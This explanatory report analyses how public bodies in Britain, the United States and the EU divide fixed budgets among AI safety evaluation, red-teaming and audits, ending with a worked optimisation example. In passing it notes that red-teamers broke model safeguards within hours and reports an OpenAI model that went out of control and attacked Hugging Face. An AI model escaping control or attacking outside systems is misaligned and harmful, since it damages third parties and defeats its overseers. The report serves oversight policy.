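# Allocating a Fixed Public Budget Across AI Safety Evaluation and Audit Work

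## The allocation problem

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. AI auditing means independently checking what the companies that develop those models claim and do. A regulator or other public funder with a fixed budget for this work has to decide how to divide the money among kinds of work and among developers, and when to change that allocation.

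The marginal value of a use of funds is the expected harm that the next pound spent on it would avert. A funder who wants to do the most good should move money from uses with low marginal value to uses with high marginal value. Nobody can observe marginal value directly, because it depends on faults that nobody has found yet and on what companies do once they know that someone is examining them.

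### What the money buys

Capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, especially in dangerous domains such as biology or cyberattack. The cheapest form is a set of questions with automatic marking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, uses these question sets for a first look at a model. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes them as "broad but shallow". More demanding tests give the model software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding hidden text on a target computer. Uplift studies, at the expensive end, compare people working with the model against people working with ordinary internet search. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, uplift studies take too much time and care to be practical in every domain. Their main use is to show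 what level of ability should cause concern, so that evaluators can watch for it with cheaper tests.

The computing bill for automated tests is largest when the tests are hardest. *AutoformBench* (2026) gives an unusually full account of these costs, though for a mathematics benchmark unrelated to safety. Nine models made 3,069 attempts at 341 tasks for $125,606, or about $41 an attempt. Failed attempts accounted for 62% of the spending. The 125 tasks that at most one model could solve, a little over a third of the set, accounted for 52%. Safety evaluators should expect a similar pattern, because they also have reason to test at the limit of what a model can do, where a new danger would first appear. Funders also can't count on cheaper models to stretch the budget. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen dramatically, but the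 price of running whole benchmarks has stayed flat or risen.

Computing is often the smaller part of an evaluation's cost. Human work was the main cost of *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a safety evaluation of how models handle conversations about mental health. The evaluation used about 125,000 automated queries to models and 218 hours of human work on training reviewers, checking their agreement and rating answers.

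These evaluations provide much stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it cannot. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators did not find the prompts, tools or extra training that would have brought it out. Partly for this reason, AISI advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

Red-teaming is an adversarial search for failures in a model or its safeguards. People with expertise in areas such as chemistry or hacking try to get something harmful out of the model, either by working through the known steps of a crime or by starting from a broad goal and seeing how far the model will go. In work for AISI's 2024 report with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke the safeguards of then-current models immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Red-teamers can find failures that no test-writer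 thought of, but AISI says that red-teaming usually covers fewer areas than automated testing and that testers typically try each scenario only once. A single attempt can prove that a failure exists but gives very little evidence of how often it would happen.

Both kinds of work also need access that money does not buy. Members of the public see only a model's answers, with its safeguards on. AISI asks developers for a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to turn safeguards off and on, the means to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers. If a developer refuses, an extra £1m for red-teaming pays only for more testing with the same access as the public. A seemingly good allocation may therefore depend on legal powers or goodwill that the funder lacks.

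An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, records and practices against a stated standard. Auditors read internal documents, interview staff, and re-run some of the company's own tests. Of the three kinds of work, only audits can show whether a company followed its own release rules, or whether customers use the same model that evaluators tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a favourable result for a company's flagship product can be correct and still mislead, because the company may run a riskier model internally. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that it describes as loose and very uncertain.

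| Level | Length | Rough cost | Auditors can detect | Auditors can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1m or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
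| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks have never met |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible with existing methods, so for now a funder mainly chooses between the top two rows.

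The three kinds of work overlap more than their definitions suggest. AISI counts red-teaming as one technique of evaluation, and even an AAL-1 audit includes a set of capability tests and some limited red-teaming. A budget line for "audit" may therefore contain a good deal of the other two, so anyone comparing two bodies' budgets has to check what each line covers. The distinction is still worth keeping because the work requires very different people and access, and a funder cannot convert one kind of staff into another just by reallocating money. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, matches types of AI audit to what they need: compliance auditors and paperwork for governance checks; machine-learning engineers and ordinary access for benchmarks; and specialists in both the danger and the technology, with access to the model's internals, for adversarial tests.

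The results of one kind of work can also determine whether another is needed. AISI's scheme has three tiers: automated tests, which take a few days; a standard tier with some manual probing, which takes one to two weeks; and full expert red-teaming, sometimes with uplift studies, which can take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) likewise recommends starting with cheap, unintrusive tests where a model's failure would be enough to rule out elevated risk. Spending the next part of the budget according to what earlier tests found is called adaptive allocation. Its weakness is that the cheap tests may miss problems the expensive ones would have caught. If they miss a lot, the money saved on later tiers isn't worth the undetected risks. AISI treats how often this happens as an open scientific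 question.

### Three decisions that get run together

"More red-teaming for company A this year" sounds like one decision but contains three.

One part of the allocation problem is how to split the budget among kinds of work. The answer depends mostly on technical facts about what each method finds, what it costs, and whether one method can substitute for another.

The budget must also be split among developers, who, unlike testing methods, can react to the split. AISI said in 2024 that it could not evaluate every released model and chose among them by estimated risk, using proxies such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. *The science and practice of proportionality* treats the burden of a test as relative to the company's size and capacity, so the same test may be reasonable for a large company and excessive for a small one.

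The funder also needs a rule for revising the allocation and the prices. This rule sets the review interval (the time between revisions of either) and the kind of news that justifies a change. It is separate from the schedule for re-examining companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, new models when they appear, and fast-changing behaviour continuously. A funder could follow that schedule exactly without ever moving money from one developer to another.

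Keeping the decisions separate matters most when results come in, because the same result can support three different corrections. Suppose an audit of A finds nothing. If A is safe, the funder is right to cut its share. If A has a fault that only red-teamers could have found, the split among kinds of work was wrong. If the auditors needed another six months, the review came too early.

### Who responds to the money

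Evaluators, whether government staff, contractors or audit firms, carry out the work, and the terms of their funding affect how hard they look, what they look for and what they report. Philanthropy and the companies under examination currently fund much of this work. Stein and colleagues warn that an auditor selected by the company has a reason to be lenient in order to be selected again. Public funding removes that reason, but Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators still need developers' cooperation to see the next model, which discourages awkward findings no matter who pays. Brundage and colleagues also list several other sources of payment, including insurers, industry levies and funds that a regulator administers, but recommend none of them because evidence is lacking.

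The developers being examined receive none of the budget. It affects them through how likely they are to be examined, how thorough the examination would be, and what would follow from a bad result. They may respond by fixing faults, hiding them, or putting their effort into whatever the tests measure.

A funder might also pay a developer for safety work, for instance through a grant to strengthen a safeguard. Such payments deserve their own heading in any budget because the same payment creates different incentives depending on who receives it. Paying an evaluator £10,000 for each fault found rewards the search for faults, while paying a developer the same amount for each repair rewards both making repairs and having many faults to repair.

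### Two ways of paying

Under a fixed-target scheme, the funder sets the quantity of each kind of work and the payment for it in advance, and keeps both fixed for the whole period. The advantage is certainty, since an audit firm that knows it will do six audits a year for three years at a known price can hire and train people for them.

Under periodic repricing, the funder resets the payment for each kind of work at intervals, based on what the work cost, what evaluators delivered or what they found. The appeal is that prices can adjust to new information in a field where a test may become trivial or far more expensive within a year.

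Both schemes answer the question of revision, but neither settles the other two decisions. A funder could reprice every quarter and keep the same bad split among developers. The schemes also apply most naturally to evaluators, who have a price to set. They affect developers through the amount and kind of scrutiny that the prices produce, unless the funder also pays developers.

### An example with invented numbers

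This report uses one simple example from here on. A public body has £10m a year to spend on evaluating and auditing three developers, A, B and C. Finding every serious fault at A would avert 60 units of harm, compared with 30 for B and 10 for C. The numbers are invented, and the units stand for whatever the body cares about, such as lives or money lost.

Let *p*A be the share of A's 60 units that the body averts with the work it buys there, and likewise for B and C. Each share lies between 0 and 1 and rises with spending. The body wants to make

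60 × *p*A + 30 × *p*B + 10 × *p*C

as large as possible while spending no more than £10m. With three kinds of work and three developers there are nine amounts to choose. Splitting the money £6m, £3m and £1m, in line with the harm at stake, is tempting, but nothing so far justifies it. The answer depends on how quickly each share rises with spending, and the example does not yet say. Perhaps A's faults are so well hidden that the first £5m finds none of them.

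At the rough prices above and an assumed $1.30 to the pound, £10m ($13m) would pay for between 21 and 43 AAL-1 audits, or at most 13 AAL-2 audits, with nothing left for separate evaluation or red-teaming. It might pay for an AAL-3 audit of one developer, if anyone could yet do the work.

### Why the sum is fixed, and who has studied the question

Legislatures commonly fund public bodies one year at a time, so a body that finds something alarming in month nine cannot simply spend next year's grant. Staff are a tighter limit than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that, around the end of 2025, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time in dedicated safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. Stein and colleagues assume that some model or security audits need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. Based on those two rough figures, the entire field could staff perhaps two or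 three dozen such audits at once. Suddenly doubling one funder's budget would, for a while, mostly raise salaries or draw people away from other evaluators.

A fixed sum is a fair description of one budget round but not of a decade, since budgets grow and people train. Even within a year there is some flexibility, because public bodies could call on a pool of accredited outside experts, as Stein and colleagues suggest.

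Few works address this exact question for AI, though several come close. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives a general mathematical model of an auditor whose budget limits the expected number of audits. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) divides a shared audit budget among the channels through which people might game a firm's decisions. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an AI developer that reacts to the audit, but the auditor rations follow-up effort and statistical precision across types of failure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates the AI market, and one of the regulator's several monthly options is to commission an audit of a particular company. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) takes the company's perspective. It calls dividing scarce red-teaming effort an optimisation problem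 and suggests that an AI system might handle it, with a human approving any large shift.

Evaluators already choose among possible assessments without a theory of how to do so. Brundage and colleagues report that they consider factors such as the system's expected risk and how much they themselves would learn from the work. Choosing work partly for what it teaches is sensible in a young field, but it can draw effort towards whichever developer offers the most interesting access.

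## How governments divide the money now

The British, American and European authorities that fund AI safety testing publish their total spending much more readily than how they divide it. Britain funds a large institute that decides internally how to divide its money. The United States funds a small centre whose regular budget has been flat for three years. The European Commission hires contractors and divided their work by type of danger before any work began, so its tender is the closest of the three arrangements to a fixed-target scheme.

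### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66m per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff and can award over £15m in grants. It also has priority access to more than £1.5bn worth of public computing through national programmes, but it can't spend that money on testers' salaries.

AISI spends part of the £66m on work other than examining models, because it also researches remedies and advises officials. Its examples of research areas are cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that may not), autonomy, influence on people, and the resilience of society. AISI gives no spending figure for any of these areas. Most of the resilience work and some of the alignment and control work seeks solutions. Spending on evaluation and red-teaming is therefore less than £66m, but how much less is unknown.

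AISI does not state whether the £15m for grants comes out of its £66m annual budget, or how many years the £15m covers. If the full £15m came out of one year's budget, grants would take 23% of it, compared with 8% a year if the money were spread evenly over three years.

Procurement records show a few very small parts of the spending in much more detail. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025) records a payment of £63,542.92 to SaferAI, a Paris organisation, to review AISI's methods of assessing risk. The purchasing office, which AISI's parent department shares with the energy department, received one tender and ran no competition, saying that technical reasons ruled one out. A larger contract, listed on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025), gave £720,000 to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for work on the International AI Safety Report between June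 2025 and March 2026. AISI hosts the report's secretariat and, according to an earlier notice on Find a Tender (2025), needed an outside body to find, employ and pay the writers. The two contracts together come to about 1.2% of a year's funding, and neither paid for model testing.

AISI has disclosed more about how it chooses what to test than about how much it spends. In its February 2024 statement, when it had about two dozen researchers, it named four areas for testing: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and safeguards. It chose areas where the risks were significant and plausible, and where it or a partner had the necessary skills. The skills requirement is sensible, since a team without chemists would learn little from a chemistry test. But it also tends to preserve the existing division of money, because an institute that spent heavily on cyber last year already has the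 specialists it needs to meet the requirement for cyber this year.

AISI's current list has separate headings for alignment and control, so it has changed the division at least in name. In 2024 it committed to adapting its scope "as necessary", but it did not say how often it would review the scope or what kind of finding would lead to a change.

AISI used training compute and availability as proxies when choosing among models, both openly released ones and those behind a company's access controls. It intended to develop more rigorous measures.

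The proxies give some indication of the harm at stake but very little of marginal value. In the example of the £10m budget, suppose that developer A trains the largest model and offers it to everyone. AISI's criteria would put A first, which fits the 60 units of harm at stake there. But they don't show how much *p*A, the share of that harm averted, would rise with another £1m. If A's own staff have already tested the model thoroughly, the next £1m might do more good at B, where nobody has done any testing. A funder could improve on the criteria by also asking how much testing others have already done at each developer and whether the developer would act on a bad result.

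### The United States

AISI's American counterpart is a division of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, but by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10m in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the money available this year at about $15m. The extra $5m is half of a $10m loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years.

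Two comparisons with Britain look inconsistent because they use different figures for the US centre's budget. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66m is about $86m, which is 8.6 times the centre's regular $10m and 5.7 times the $15m that includes the loan. The loan narrows the gap for only two years.

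Congress has considered giving the centre more money. H.R. 9363 would give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20m a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate in a separate act. The House science committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100m a year. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that sum and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's two sources on the discussions said instead that a procedural rule stopped larger sums before anyone formally introduced them. The House Committee on Appropriations had set a ceiling of $20m, which the bill already reached. The two accounts disagree about whether an amendment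 was ever formally introduced, but they can both be right about the motives. The $20m does not come from an estimate of what another dollar of testing would achieve in either account.

The centre might also struggle at first to spend a budget increase to $100m. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee in July that the centre could use more resources but that recruiting is difficult, because people who can test AI models earn much more at private companies. He wants experts to come for "tours of duty". This supports the earlier point that staff are a tighter limit than money, though more money could fund higher pay.

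Funding for fiscal 2027 was unsettled in November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would cut science agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, by 31%, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). A summary of the Senate's version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1bn for NIST but no separate line for the centre. Neither figure determines the centre's funding, because $10m is so small relative to NIST's budget that the centre's funding could shrink or grow several times over whether NIST's total rises or falls.

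It has become harder during 2026 to see how the $10m is divided among developers. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Those pages and assessments were the public's main evidence of which companies the centre examined. Members of Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August, and the Associated Press found in November that the centre had still not resumed publishing them.

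The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The article does not show that anyone in the White House has changed a test result or chosen which company to test. Supporters of the arrangement argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

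Political influence over allocation is still a serious concern. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. If political favour can decide who leads the centre, it could also decide which developers the centre examines, and outsiders would struggle to notice without published assessments.

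Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre, even though both companies are American. This is weak evidence about how much each body achieves per dollar, because developers decide what goes into those documents and the American centre may have reported findings to the government that nobody made public.

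Developers give the centre access to their models voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make review compulsory and involve the National Security Agency (NSA), according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

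Evaluators now choose models to fit their budget, but under this bill the budget would have to cover however much work developers' release dates created. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of money would leave some models unreviewed, most likely in months when several companies released at once. The 30-day limit would also narrow the choice of methods. AISI's quicker tiers of testing would fit, but full expert red-teaming or even an AAL-1 audit might not.

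### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It has legal powers that AISI and the American centre lack. Under Articles 89 and 92 of the Act, it can monitor developers' compliance and evaluate their models, and under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. Other things equal, a pound spent finding a fault averts more harm if the funder can also do something about it.

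The AI Office put out a tender in 2025 for contractors to help with this work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, written shortly before bidding opened, gave the value as €9.08m. A copy of the notice on the Romanian tender portal licitatia.ro, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is dated 10 July 2025 and estimates the value at €9.33m, 2.8% more. Bids closed on 25 August 2025.

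The €9m pays for outside technical help over the life of the contracts and excludes the AI Office's own staff. Comparing it with AISI's £66m a year would therefore make the European effort look smaller than it is.

The Commission split the tender into six lots, each with its own contractor or group of contractors. Five lots each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyberattack; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation of people; and "sociotechnical" risks. Lot 6 provides the other five with software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

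According to the notice for the tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors on the five danger lots share a similar list of tasks:

- holding workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of risk should cause concern
- building new tests that only the Commission can see
- fitting existing public tests into the same scheme
- writing a standard procedure and report template for assessing risk
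- carrying out complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies
- briefing the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and methods

The notice's summary describes the scope of each lot but gives no prices. As a rough illustration, an even split of €9.08m would give each lot about €1.5m, or roughly €500,000 a year over three years, for everything on the list, including any uplift study. With that budget, a contractor would probably have to choose between one large study and a steady run of smaller jobs.

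The Commission has awarded Lot 1, on CBRN risks, to a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The other members are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The work lasts three years from early 2026. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4, which covers manipulation. The announcement does not include a price for either piece of work.

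Some of these suppliers have also worked for the other two governments. SaferAI reviewed AISI's methods, and SecureBio already had an award from the American centre for similar evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). The three governments are buying partly from the same few teams, so extra money from one may simply delay work for another. But a team that has built a biology test for one government should be able to build one for another more cheaply, if the first government lets it reuse the work.

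The tender fixed the division among types of danger in mid-2025, for work that will run, on Lot 1 at least, until early 2029. Within a lot, the AI Office can adapt its spending because evaluations are ordered on demand. It can, for example, order red-teaming after a cheap test gives a worrying result. The notice also sets no shares for individual developers, so the AI Office can have the same contractors evaluate whichever company's models it thinks most dangerous.

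Moving money between lots is the hard part. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Such an incident falls under both the cyber lot and the loss-of-control lot. If the AI Office responded by doubling the funding for those two lots, it would have to find new funds or take money from contractors who had already hired people for the other lots. The contract terms determine how much it may take, but neither the notice's summary nor FAR.AI's announcement includes them.

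A fixed division does protect work on dangers that attract less attention. Without its own lot, work on manipulation might lose its funding every time a cyberattack made the news. Specialists in biological threats are also more likely to join a three-year project than one that the client could cancel after a quiet quarter. Whether those benefits outweigh the loss of flexibility depends partly on how fast the dangers change relative to each other, which the Commission had to guess before it had any results.

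### Who should build the tests

The three governments also differ in who does the work. AISI builds and runs many tests itself and gives grants to outsiders. The AI Office relies on contractors for much of its technical work. The American centre has its own testers and has bought at least some biological evaluations from SecureBio.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an Oxford-led group, offers nine criteria for choosing who should develop a given test. It compares four arrangements: government teams, government working with contractors, independent groups with grants, and AI companies themselves. A funder first identifies who is capable of developing the test, then considers which of them is suitable, given problems such as the conflict of interest when a company assesses its own model.

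Considering capability first is useful because independence does little good if a team cannot build the test. For some tests, only the developer may be capable, and the funder then has to decide whether a test built by someone with a conflict of interest is better than no test. The criteria help a funder choose a supplier for a test it already wants, but they don't help it decide how much to spend on that test compared with another test or an audit.

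### Audits outside the public budget

The public money in these records goes mainly to evaluation, red-teaming and research. Audits mostly depend on contracts that the companies themselves sign, so the split between kinds of work partly reflects who pays.

American politicians have recently been building on private-sector evaluation. California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind the two bills, acknowledged that evaluators' contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate are the weak point. An expert group was due to advise the governor in November on whether to place evaluators inside the leading companies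 and whether to define an adequate audit.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House in September 2026 that they would work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the promise voluntary and reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess. A company that both hires the auditor and decides what the audit covers also decides how to allocate the money in its own part of the market.

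A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the American centre license and oversee the organisations that audit models, according to Transformer. The leading companies would have to have a licensed auditor, but could still ignore its recommendations. Public money would then pay for overseeing auditors, which should cost much less than doing the audits, although the centre would learn about developers mostly at second hand.

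Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits. The value of such a measure to a public funder depends on who picks the auditor and who pays. In the example, at the rough prices that Brundage and colleagues give, one AAL-1 audit a year at each of A, B and C would cost between $0.9m and $1.8m in total, or about £0.7m to £1.4m. Three AAL-2 audits would cost at least £2.3m. If the developers paid, the funder could move that part of its £10m to evaluation and red-teaming.

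An annual audit requirement saves the funder money, but it sets the same quantity of audit for every company it covers, whether the harm at stake is 60 units or 10. Because the law also fixes the frequency, even a funder with strong evidence that company A needs two audits and company C needs none would have to pay for A's second audit itself. A company that picks its own auditor may also pick a lenient one, and the funder may then end up paying to repeat some of the checks.

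The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits, so that companies would not choose their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' books. They prefer private auditors under federal oversight to a government testing agency because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

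They start from the premise that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. That goes too far, since AISI, a government body, tests leading models before release. The premise is much closer to true for audits. Assigning auditors centrally would remove an auditor's obvious reason to please the company, and experiments in other industries have tested this idea directly.

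The opt-in fee is the weaker part because companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join, and a company could leave after a harsh audit. The scheme might still help a public funder, which could spend more of its £10m on C if A and B joined and paid for their own audits while C stayed out. However, C has only 10 units of harm at stake in the example, so staying out would justify examining it more closely but not, by itself, spending most of the money on it.

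### What the records leave out

The table sets out how far the records described here answer the questions that a funder would ask.

| Question | UK institute | US centre | EU tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £66m a year | $10m a year; about $15m in 2026 with the loan | €9.08m or €9.33m over the contracts' life |
| Division by danger | Areas named, without sums | No sums | Six lots, without sums in the notice's summary |
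| Division by developer | Selection criteria, without sums | No sums | No shares set in the notice |
| Reasons for the division | Significance of the risk and available skills | None stated | Legal purpose stated; no reason for the size of each lot |
| Rule for revising it | A general promise to adapt | None stated for the division | Depends on contract terms |

Government accounts, answers to parliamentary questions and full tender specifications may contain more detailed figures, but spending per developer would still be difficult to report because much of the cost is shared. Once a contractor has built a biology test, AISI or the AI Office can run it on every company's models, so any division of the building cost among the companies would be arbitrary. Days of expert time spent on each developer would be a better measure, and expert time is also the resource in shortest supply.

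Governments have a reasonable argument for keeping even that figure private. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results, and a developer that knew its share of next year's expert time could similarly plan around it. That argument is much weaker for past years. A government could publish, a year late, how many days it spent on each developer and what kinds of work it did, while revealing little about its current plans.

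The same defence hardly justifies withholding the reasons for a division, since a funder could explain why it gives cyber twice as much as manipulation without revealing any test questions. Without such explanations, outsiders can't tell whether a division reflects estimates of harm, the skills of current staff, or last year's figures carried forward.

The largest gap is the lack of rules for revising allocations. Congress can change the American centre's total every year, but that process doesn't determine when money should move from one developer to another. AISI has promised to adapt, but it decides when to do so and on what evidence. If AISI halved its work on one company next year, the public would have no stated rule to help them judge whether the company had become safer, the testers had left, or the company had stopped giving access.

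## Models in which developers do not react

Before a government can publish reasons for its allocation, it needs a way to work out what a good allocation is. In the simplest models, each developer has some faults, evaluators search for them, and developers behave the same way however the funder divides the money. Real developers do react, as the next section discusses, but these models are enough to derive several useful results.

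### Equal marginal value

Suppose the last £100,000 spent on developer A averts 0.3 units of harm and the last £100,000 spent on B averts 0.1. Moving £100,000 from B to A would avert about 0.2 more units of harm. The funder should keep moving money as long as such a gap exists. If returns diminish, so that each extra pound at a developer does less good than the one before, every transfer narrows the gap. The best allocation therefore equalises marginal value across all the uses that get money. A use should get nothing if even its first pound would do less good than the last pound spent elsewhere.

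Economists call this common marginal value the shadow price of the budget. It is the harm that one more pound would avert if spent well. A funder could use it to argue for a larger grant or to judge a new proposal. If a project averts less harm per pound than the shadow price, the funder should turn it down even though it would do some good.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive the same rule for an organisation that divides a testing budget between making failures rarer and stopping failures from causing harm. Their model multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that it causes harm, so the value of each kind of spending depends on the other. If staff can stop nearly every failure in time, making failures rarer is worth little. The paper describes returns as diminishing but leaves that condition out of the proof,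 where the formula requires only that spending helps. If returns increase with spending, the split that equalises marginal values can be the worst one available.

Search theorists use the rule to look for lost objects. In *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), the searcher looks in each place until its rate of return falls to a set minimum, and gradually lowers that minimum. The searcher therefore starts with the most promising places and adds others as the minimum falls.

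### Solving the £10m example

The example with developers A, B and C needs a curve that relates spending to harm averted. Let *w* be the harm at stake at a developer (60, 30 or 10 units) and *x* the amount spent there in £m. The harm averted is

*w*(1 − e^(−*x*/2)),

where e is about 2.718. The first £1m averts 39% of the harm at stake, the second averts 39% of what is left, and so on. The curve assumes that the funder has already found a sensible mix of evaluation, red-teaming and audit for each developer.

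Majumdar and Chavan (2026) give some grounds for this shape in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They assume that each round of testing finds any given remaining flaw with probability at least ε, and that the developer permanently repairs every flaw found. The chance that a flaw survives *t* rounds is then at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The example's curve corresponds to a chance of about 5% of finding a given remaining flaw for every £100,000 spent.

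Each of those assumptions can fail. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can undo earlier safety work, and that longer conversations make new attacks possible. Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Testers will tend to find the easy ones first, so later rounds will probably achieve less than the curve predicts.

In the example, setting the marginal value at each developer, (*w*/2)e^(−*x*/2), equal to a common value λ gives *x* = 2 ln(*w*/2λ), where ln is the natural logarithm. The three amounts add up to £10m when λ, the shadow price, is about 2.47 units per £m. An extra £1m would avert slightly less, about 2.3 units, because returns fall as the money is spent.

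The table compares the best split with two simpler ones, and repeats the comparison with a different budget or a different curve for A.

| Case | Best split (A, B, C) | Harm averted: best split | Harm averted: in proportion to harm at stake | Harm averted: equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10m | £5.0m, £3.6m, £1.4m | 85.15 | 84.25 | 81.11 |
| £3m | £2.2m, £0.8m, nothing | 49.92 | 47.87 | 39.35 |
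| £20m | £8.3m, £6.9m, £4.7m | 97.20 | 94.68 | 96.43 |
| £10m, with A's faults four times as quick to find | £2.3m, £5.0m, £2.8m | 94.34 | 87.24 | 92.37 |

With £10m, the best split averts less than one unit more than the proportional one. One reason is that small departures from the best split make little difference, because the money does nearly as much good in one place as in another. Moving £100,000 from A to B reduces the total averted by about 0.01 units. Moving £1m reduces it by about 1.3, so a mistake ten times as large does roughly a hundred times the damage. The other reason is that £10m is enough to avert most of the 100 units under any sensible split. Even an equal split averts 81, so a better one can avert at most 19 more.

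The gaps are larger with a smaller budget. With £3m, an equal split puts £1m into C, where there is little to find, and averts about a fifth less harm than the best split.

They can also grow when money is plentiful, for a different reason. The best split gives A the first £1.4m, divides further money between A and B until the total reaches £5.8m, and then funds C as well. From that point, each developer gets the same share of every extra pound. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves the equivalent result for a search over a continuous area. A proportional split still gives A six times as much as C long after most of A's faults are gone, and with £20m it does worse than an equal split.

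The last row of the table shows the clearest danger of allocating funds by the harm at stake. If A's faults are very easy to find, A should get the smallest share, even though it is the most dangerous developer. The proportional split spends £6m at A and loses 7 units compared with the best split. A funder who relied only on AISI's proxies for risk could make the same mistake.

### When tasks come in whole units

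So far the example has treated money as divisible, but a funder cannot buy part of an audit. Choosing whole tasks to get the most value within a budget is called the knapsack problem. Finding the exact solution is hard when there are many tasks, but a public funder may have few enough for a computer to check every combination. Twenty tasks, for example, give about a million combinations. It is harder to know what each combination is worth, because tests overlap.

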